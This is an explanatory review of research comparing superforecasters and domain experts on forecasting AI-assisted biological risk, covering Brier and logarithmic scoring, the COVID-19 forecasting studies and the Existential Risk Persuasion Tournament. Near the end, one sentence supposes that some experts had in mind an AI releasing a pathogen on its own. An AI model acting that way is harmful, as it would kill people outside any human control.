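# Generalist forecasters and domain experts on AI and biological risk

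## The forecasters, the questions and how forecasts are scored

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, have become good enough at biology to answer specialist questions, help plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. This is useful to a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have asked people to quantify that danger. Most of the work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. The researchers put the same questions to superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) and domain experts (people with professional knowledge of part of the subject).

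Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic requires knowledge of several fields. One has to judge how fast the models will improve, which is a matter of machine learning, and how much good advice helps a beginner in a laboratory, which virologists know best. One also has to judge who would want to cause an epidemic and with what means. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from organized groups that can pool their skills. It treats insiders and states separately, since insiders can bypass safeguards and states have less to gain from AI relative to what they can already do. Few people know machine learning, virology and the behaviour of attackers, so even a specialist has to guess at most of the problem. Generalists lack expertise in all three subjects but have practice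 at forecasting.

### Who the forecasters are

The word "superforecaster" has a fairly strict meaning, which comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Entrants gave probabilities for events with a clear outcome, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. One of the competing university teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, including a Brooklyn filmmaker and a retired pipe installer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. At the end of each year the team picked the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, and had them work together.

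Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. With thousands of entrants, somebody will come top by luck, but lucky people should fall back towards the average the next year. Some of the superforecasters' accuracy may have come from working in teams, since the project found that teamwork and training in probability both improved accuracy. Better forecasters also did better on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and were readier to change their minds. How often a person updated a forecast was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

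*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also counts people who qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds its best performers to the pool. Both routes select people mostly for forecasting geopolitics, and neither selects them for their knowledge of biology.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the institute's AI panel, described how he handles technical questions outside his field. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 or 2040. Mayland did very little mathematics. He read the prize rules, found that a solution doesn't count until two years after publication,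 and largely for that reason put 2027 at 2%. He then considered how seriously to take a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be eighteen months away, and settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Careful reading and a sense of whom to believe are also useful in biology, but they may be poor substitutes for practical knowledge, such as how often cells die when a beginner handles them.

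The word "expert" covers people whose knowledge hardly overlaps. A virologist knows from practice which procedures fail and why, but may never have had to think about terrorists. Biosecurity experts study threats, safeguards and policy, and some of them have never done lab work. AI experts can judge how fast models are improving, but often little else that affects biological risk; the 339 experts on the panel that Murphy and colleagues run include highly cited computer scientists and technical staff at AI companies, but also economists and policy specialists.

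Studies divide the groups differently. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts for the survey in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology (hands-on laboratory work), 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in wet-lab biology only. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues treated 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists as separate groups. This makes it possible to see whether laboratory knowledge improves forecasts, though the virologists' results are noisy because there were only 17 of them.

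### What the forecasters had to predict

The questions fall into three kinds, and how far to trust the answers depends a good deal on whether events can correct them.

AI capability milestones are stated levels of performance. The most important one here is matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Anyone with access to the test and the model can quickly check whether the model has reached such a milestone. Most forecasters in FRI's survey expected a model to match the best team only after 2030, but one had done so by April 2025.

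Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that benchmark scores do not capture manual skill, or whether a novice can get the right answer out of a model. The second kind of question is therefore about the results of experiments that measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with what they can do using the internet alone. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet or the internet plus LLMs during eight weeks in a laboratory. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the LLMs. Forecasters had to predict what share of each group would complete three core tasks, and they had the answer within months.

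Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, use it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for gains between one model version and the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot study, separates being better informed from being better at laboratory work, because laboratory work draws on tacit knowledge that people usually acquire only through years of practice. A trial with novices is evidence about those novices, those tasks and the models available at the time. A trained group with its own laboratory might gain more or less from AI.

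The third kind of question, and the one policymakers care about most, is about the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic. The definition of such an epidemic can affect forecasts more than it might seem. FRI's survey set the threshold at more than 100,000 deaths. Parry and colleagues set it at 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and they counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. A forecaster who thinks terrorists are incompetent could still give a high probability under that definition because they worry about laboratory leaks.

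*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on the catastrophe, and the questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on catastrophic risks gathered forecasts from 169 people in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved and could be scored, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but these did not include the long-term risks the tournament was set up to study.

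### Medians, ranges and conditions

Researchers usually report a group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. The choice between the median and the mean matters when probabilities are small. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer.

The interquartile range runs from the 25th percentile of the answers to the 75th, so it covers the middle half of the group. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3% and the interquartile range ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The median alone doesn't show that some respondents were close to dismissing the danger while others considered it one of the larger risks a government faces.

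That range describes disagreement between forecasters, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues measured both on their AI panel by asking each forecaster for a low, a middle and a high estimate. Across questions of that type, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%, so an interquartile range of medians alone would have left out about half of the variation.

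A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. FRI's median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matches the top virology team. Any one person's overall forecast has to be the average of their forecasts with and without that milestone, weighted by how likely they think the milestone is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the milestone can therefore give the milestone at most a one-in-five chance (0.3 divided by 1.5), and less if they see any risk without it. Once the milestone arrives, that person ought to move to 1.5% or explain what else has changed.

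Group medians need not follow this rule, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next. The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the capability itself, because a forecaster who imagines AI passing the virology test may infer that AI is advancing quickly in general and raise the estimate for that reason too.

### The Brier score

Forecasts must be expressed as numbers to be scored. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, complained at a conference panel that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% and so can never be wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

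The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 25% to an event that then happens, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, so the second did better, though neither did well. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.06, and the first forecaster would have done better. Some researchers, including Karger and colleagues, add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

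The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. A forecaster who raises a forecast to sound responsible, or lowers it to sound calm, gets a worse score on average.

Researchers average over many events because a single event is weak evidence of skill. Tetlock names two properties they look for. Calibration means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Resolution means that a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't, instead of saying 50% to everything. Forecasts of laboratory results need another scoring rule because the outcome is a percentage rather than a yes or no. Parry and colleagues scored estimates on 12 questions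 with known answers, using a rule that rewards estimates for being both close and informative.

### Why nobody can score the epidemic forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. If a year passes without an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. The lower forecast scores better by about 0.0002.

A likelihood ratio shows how little the year has taught anyone. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of a year with no epidemic is 0.997. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 0.985. Each quiet year therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of

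0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

and n quiet years favour it by that factor raised to the power n. After ten years the evidence stands at about 1.13 to 1, which should move hardly anyone. For tenfold evidence, a fairly modest standard, n has to be ln(10) / ln(0.997/0.985), or about 190 years.

Even an epidemic would not settle which figure is right. It would favour the higher one by a factor of five (1.5/0.3), and about 133 years without an epidemic would cancel that out. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for two centuries, but the forecasts are needed because AI may change it within a few years.

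For rare events, Karger and colleagues instead recommend the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, this score separates 0.3% from 0.03% much more sharply than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who called the event impossible gets minus infinity, which no later score can offset. The logarithmic score is better for small probabilities, but there are still few epidemics to score forecasts against. Under this score too, the gap between the two forecasters grows by only 0.012 in each year without an epidemic.

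People may also be unable to make such fine distinctions. Karger and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' tournament predictions to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the finer detail was informative. But this does not show that forecasters can distinguish 0.3% from 1.5%, since both round to zero.

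One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues favour. Organizers split accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The result is available in days, even for a question about the next 25 years. The hope is that thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict what other careful forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues note that reciprocal scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy on short-run questions. One reason *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives for preferring superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe is that people with lower forecasts of catastrophic risk did better at predicting others' forecasts. The weakness of the method is that teams can score well by sharing a mistake, as two teams would have if both had wrongly expected AI to match the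 virologists after 2030.

The other approach is to find earlier questions that can be checked and whose answers should change the final number. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of such questions, using the debate over AI risk as their test case. For epidemics, one such question could be how novices perform in a laboratory trial. Forecasters predict the result and say beforehand how far each possible result would move their estimate of an epidemic. Their forecast of the trial can be scored once it ends, but nobody can score their judgment of how far the result should move the epidemic estimate.

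## Generalists and specialists compared in other fields

Nobody can yet score the epidemic forecasts, so the case for asking superforecasters about epidemics rests on their record in other subjects. Few studies have tested the popular claim that generalists beat experts, and in most of those the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of the subject.

A group of generalists could forecast better than a group of specialists because its members are more skilled with probabilities, considering how often similar events happen and not letting a good story sway them. It could also do better because researchers averaged many forecasts, so that individual mistakes cancelled out, or because its members had practised on hundreds of questions and seen the outcomes. Virologists can practise too, and researchers can average their forecasts, so an advantage that comes from practice or averaging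 is no reason to prefer generalists.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

Tetlock began tracking political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism, who made more than 82,000 predictions inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives the total as 28,000. Both counts may be right, since many questions had three possible answers (for example, that inflation would rise, fall or stay the same) and the experts gave a probability for each.

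The average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview about *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock named overconfidence as the main finding. But Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did worse than the experts and simple algorithms did better.

Many readers remember Tetlock's book as showing that well-informed generalists match specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, left it out of its main evidence because nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock ran the study. When Leech later checked the book, he found that the "dilettantes" who kept up with the specialists were people with PhDs forecasting outside their precise area.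 A virologist forecasting a bacterial outbreak would be a dilettante in this sense, but a retired pipe installer would not. Undergraduates did far worse than both the specialists and the dilettantes. So the study suggests only that the last few years of specialization add little to someone who already knows a lot.

The book has better evidence that skill matters. Tetlock divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions accounted for 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%. Foxes did better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs did worse inside theirs. Both groups were experts, so a difference in education is unlikely to explain this. Extra knowledge seems to have helped the foxes, who held their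 theories loosely, and given the hedgehogs more material for defending a favourite theory.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. A Washington Post column reported an early version of this claim in November 2013, after someone leaked results from the tournament. Leech and Yagudin traced the evidence to a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covers 139 geopolitical questions from 2013 and 2014.

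The analysts made their forecasts through a prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the group's probability. Goldstein and colleagues compared that market with about twenty ways of combining the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. The most accurate method gave more weight to volunteers with good records, relevant expertise and favourable psychological test results, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Its average error on a version of the Brier score was 0.15, about 35% lower than the 0.23 for the analysts' market.

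The result depended on how the volunteers' forecasts were combined. When the volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts, and their simple average was notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody applied the same algorithm to the analysts' forecasts, so it's hard to say how much of the 35% is due to the people and how much to the algorithm. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best method after seeing the results, though they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

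The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the comparison did not include a pool made up only of superforecasters. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Good Judgment said it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

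The analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting, noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. Analysts may also give secret information too much weight because it is secret. The volunteers received gift cards worth about $150 for a year's work, which may have made them try harder.

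Comparing forecasters with analysts' written reports is harder still. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and state the probabilities they implied. The analysts' own prediction market was more accurate than these inferred probabilities. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, disputed the result. One of his objections was that readers whose personal forecasts were more accurate also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The reports' scores may therefore reflect the readers' accuracy more than the reports' own.

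Leech and Yagudin concluded, with 99% confidence, that good forecasters beat the public and, with 95% confidence, that they beat simple models. They were much less sure how forecasters compare with experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. The review took a little over two person-weeks, so they may have missed studies, but they would probably have found a large and well-documented advantage if there were one.

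The project's other results don't separate skill from practice. Tetlock attributes superforecasters' accuracy to habits of mind rather than inside knowledge, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, found support for four mutually reinforcing explanations: cognitive ability and style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better working environment. A statistical model that combined such measures had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so it explained about 41% of the variation.

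### COVID-19 forecasts

COVID-19 let researchers compare people's predictions on a biological question that had an answer. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for four predictions about the pandemic at the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They also looked separately at the 524 members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The table gives each group's median answer. Of the actual outcomes, only the number of deaths comes from official counts, and the other three are estimates.

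| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts were closer on all four questions, though they too expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred. The numerate laypeople did nearly as well on deaths, but only because two large mistakes partly offset each other. They expected about an eighth of the actual infections and thought the virus was two and a half times as deadly as it was. A forecast of epidemic risk also depends on several quantities multiplied together, so a generalist's reasonable final figure could rest on mistakes that a specialist would spot.

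Recchia and colleagues also asked everyone for ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate laypeople's 0.7 and the whole public sample's 0.5. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, similarly found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people, but that both groups underestimated what was coming.

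The experts in Recchia and colleagues' survey did better than the public both individually and when the researchers pooled each group's ranges, so averaging can't explain their advantage. Practice is also an unlikely explanation, since everyone answered once and got no feedback. The experts may have known more or been more skilled with probabilities, but the survey can't separate these two explanations. They included 65 statisticians and 44 mathematical modellers, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The survey also doesn't show how superforecasters would have done, because the public sample wasn't selected for forecasting ability.

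Studies that did recruit practised forecasters mostly mixed them with experts or left experts out. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) invited 16 experts to join the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and pooled the two groups because it aimed to combine human forecasts with computer models. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaged their answers, but included no generalists for comparison.

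Results from the same project do show how much averaging helped. For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) collected 2,021 forecasts from 404 people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021. The combined forecast was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual ones. It was also closer than an ensemble of up to 48 computer models on three of six questions about weekly cases and four of six about weekly deaths.

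Participants received feedback by email, and their error on weekly cases fell from 58% in the first survey to 15% in the sixth. The drop may reflect learning, but the error was 73% in the fifth survey. Cases were also falling for much of the period, which may have made the later questions easier. Measuring how much of the change was due to practice would require a control group that received no feedback.

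A British study from the summer of 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, distinguished self-declared experts from other participants. The experts tended to be better calibrated on cases, but not on deaths. In the German, Polish and British studies, people tended to predict cases better than computer models did, but predicted deaths worse. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that this was still true when researchers counted only self-declared experts.

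### Predicting the results of experiments

The closest precedent for forecasting a laboratory trial comes from economics. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different incentives. They showed forecasters the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academic experts, 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers who had not taken part.

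The experts' average forecast missed by 93 points, about 5% of the typical score, while the typical expert working alone missed by 169. Averaging five experts cut the error to 114 and averaging twenty cut it to 99. DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model:

forecast = true result + shared error + personal bias + noise

Averaging n forecasts divides the typical size of the noise by √n but doesn't reduce the shared error, which comes from everyone misreading a treatment in the same way. Going from 20 experts to all 208 improved the forecast by only six points, so most of the remaining error was probably shared.

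The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts over all 15 treatments. On a single treatment, though, 37% of the experts typically beat the average, similar to the 38% of individual forecasts that did so in the COVID-19 study. The average is more accurate overall because it is rarely far off, while people who beat it on one question tend to do worse than it on the next. This advantage builds up over many questions, so it is smaller for anyone who needs a single estimate of epidemic risk.

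Experts with more expertise were not more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts did no better if they had published on the subject of a treatment or had used the online workforce in their own research. As a group, experts predicted the size of the results better than undergraduates, business students and online workers did, but they were no better at predicting the order. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking of the treatments, against 0.83 for the experts. The online workers had a good idea of which incentives work best, but their guesses were too low overall. In a trial of AI assistance, predicting the ranking well would be less useful than predicting the size of the effect, because policymakers need to know how much AI helps.

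DellaVigna and Pope then looked for superforecasters. They used each person's time on the survey, confidence, and accuracy on one treatment (a payment of 4 cents) to predict who would do well on the rest. The top fifth of the students chosen this way beat the experts by 15% individually. In groups of 20, the selected students missed by 76 points and the selected online workers by 81, compared with 101 for the experts.

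This is the cleanest evidence that a skill for forecasting exists apart from expertise. The groups were the same size, so averaging helped them equally, and nobody got feedback between forecasts, so practice doesn't explain the result. Extra pay for accuracy didn't improve the online workers' forecasts. Trying the task first didn't help them either, but ten minutes of pressing keys provides far less experience than years in a virology laboratory. The skill may also be fairly simple, since forecasters knew the results for payments of nothing, 1 cent and 10 cents and could estimate the 4-cent result by choosing a sensible value between them.

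In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 53,298 forecasters across 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field again did not improve accuracy. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than average, while repeat forecasters in general did not, which suggests that practice is not enough without motivation or ability. Forecasters who did well on one study also tended to do well on others.

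Forecasters also overestimated how well treatments would work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that specialists made the same mistake about behavioural interventions and were no more accurate than simple rules. A generalist who knew nothing about the field could beat them by assuming that most interventions work less well than hoped. This may partly explain why superforecasters came closest to the result of the laboratory trial with novices.

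### Technical questions and very rare events

The superforecasters showed their skill on questions that resolved within months and that anyone could research from the news. Questions about biological risk take longer to resolve and are harder to research that way. A generalist who reads widely may still never come across the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. DellaVigna and Pope caution that experts might do better on subjects with more institutional detail than the key-pressing task they studied. Leech and Yagudin similarly give a 40% probability that expertise brings significant returns in machine learning, and they suggest recruiting competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

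Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, come closest to testing this. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, on subjects where change is rare. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. One possible reason is that judging whether a country can build a bomb takes technical knowledge, while borders depend on politics that any well-read person can follow. A deliberate epidemic is more like the nuclear case, because someone must both want to cause one and be able to.

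A good forecasting record is less informative when the events are rare, even if the forecaster is skilled. If each of the 139 questions in the intelligence comparison had been about an event with a 0.3% chance, the expected number of events would have been 0.4. Nobody could tell from such a set whether a forecaster who says 0.3% is well calibrated or ten times too low.

The methods that made the volunteers so accurate could even do harm here. One common way to push a combined forecast towards 0% or 100% is to convert it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiply by a constant and convert it back. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. This modest change often improves accuracy on political questions, because averaging tends to leave forecasts too close to 50%. But the same constant would cut a 0.3% estimate of the risk of an epidemic about eighteenfold, to about 0.017%. In a year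 without an epidemic, that change would improve the Brier score by less than 0.00001.

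## Tournaments and panels on catastrophic risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom only 14 specialized in biological risk, to forecast disasters that might kill a large part of humanity. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops assumed the risks were big enough to matter, but hardly anyone stated an estimate. He wanted to publish both groups' estimates, even though both might be wrong.

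### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, debated the questions, and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, everyone could read what other teams had written and revise once more. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

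The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some long-run questions, they used a form of reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. They also paid bonuses for written reasons that persuaded others.

Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that fourteen of the tournament's questions concerned biology. Participants had to answer three of them and could choose among the rest. The organizers kept the worst scenarios out of the team discussions because a team describing how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could write something useful to an attacker. They asked about that scenario and about human extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. The teams discussed a smaller disaster in which a pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population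 (about 80 million people) within five years.

### Forecasts for natural and engineered pathogens

The table gives each group's median probability that the event happens by 2100. The figures for 1% of the population come from the last stage of the tournament, and the others from the closing survey. "Natural" covers any pathogen that has not been genetically engineered, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

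| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters were less than a factor of three apart on a pandemic that kills 1% of people, but a hundredfold apart on extinction from an engineered pathogen. If an engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity, the experts' medians imply a one-in-three chance that it goes on to kill nearly everyone (1% divided by 3%), while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in eighty. These ratios are only approximate, since they compare group medians, but most of the disagreement seems to be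 about whether a pathogen that had killed 10% of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. Judging that requires knowledge of viruses and also guesses about how governments and isolated communities would respond.

The groups also disagreed much more about the next few decades than about the rest of the century. For an engineered pathogen that kills 1% of people, superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, while the experts gave 1.22% and 8%. Clancy converted these into average yearly risks. The experts' figure nearly doubles, from 0.18% a year before 2030 to 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.05% for the second half of the century, the same as the superforecasters' figure for that period. Clancy treats the rise and fall as weak evidence, because most of the changes are small compared with the noise in the medians.

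### The reasons they wrote down

For natural pandemics, most teams started from the historical record. They usually put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing 1% of people at between 0.1% and 0.5%, most often 0.3% to 0.35%, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. A yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35% implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median is about a sixth of that and the experts' a little over a third, so both groups thought the world had become much safer. Williams reports that they mostly credited vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. Some forecasters also pointed to factors that raise the risk, such as travel, ageing populations and changes in land use. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics in history struck people with no immunity to a pathogen that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas.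 In today's connected world, a comparable death toll would probably require a pathogen new to humans.

The historical record was less useful for questions about weapons and laboratory escapes. Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War killed more than 1,000 people, but no suspected attack has killed 100,000, unless the siege of Caffa in 1346 brought plague to Europe, which is doubtful. Teams argued over whether to count failed attacks and suspected leaks. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions.

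The forecasters then had to rely on arguments. Most teams expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people, and several forecasters thought that making one would be easier than defending against it. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both deadly and contagious enough. Many also doubted that anyone would want to make one, since a pathogen is expensive to develop and impossible to aim, and there are simpler ways to kill people. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone wouldn't care that a pathogen can't be aimed.

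Experts were not consistently more worried than superforecasters about specific kinds of event. The median superforecaster expected 0.68 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median expert expected 0.5. (A disputed case such as COVID-19 would count as a fraction of an event, based on how likely a panel thought a leak was.) Experts expected more bioweapon attacks killing over 1,000 people, 3.4 compared with 2. But for attacks killing over 100,000, the experts' medians were zero, while the superforecasters' were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for non-state actors. The superforecasters' two medians add up to about 0.7% a year, more than twice the 0.3% that the median expert gave for a human-caused epidemic of that size in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey.

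The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million people by 2050, yet expected no attack that killed even 100,000. Laboratory leaks could account for the difference only if about one deadly leak in six killed some 80 million people (0.08 divided by 0.5). Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with those for each route. The experts may also have had another route in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. Since most of the biological questions were optional, different experts may have answered different ones.

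### Fourteen experts, then seven

All the expert medians come from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the opening survey and seven the closing one, compared with 89 and 73 superforecasters. The fourteen included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, with some overlap. Six specialized in health security and the rest in technology policy, infectious disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering; Williams lists no virologists.

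If the seven were a random sample of all biosecurity experts, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would have an 87.5% chance of containing the whole field's median. When individual answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, that range may be too wide to be of much use.

The seven were not a random sample either. The organizers recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk and through the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are unusually interested in it. Among all the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reply to a reader's question in the comments on Williams said that the biorisk experts were probably more worried than, for example, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference would be. Recruitment may therefore explain part of the gap between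 the groups. But people who have studied engineered pathogens closely and found good reason to worry are also more likely to work for organizations focused on existential risk, so the bias doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

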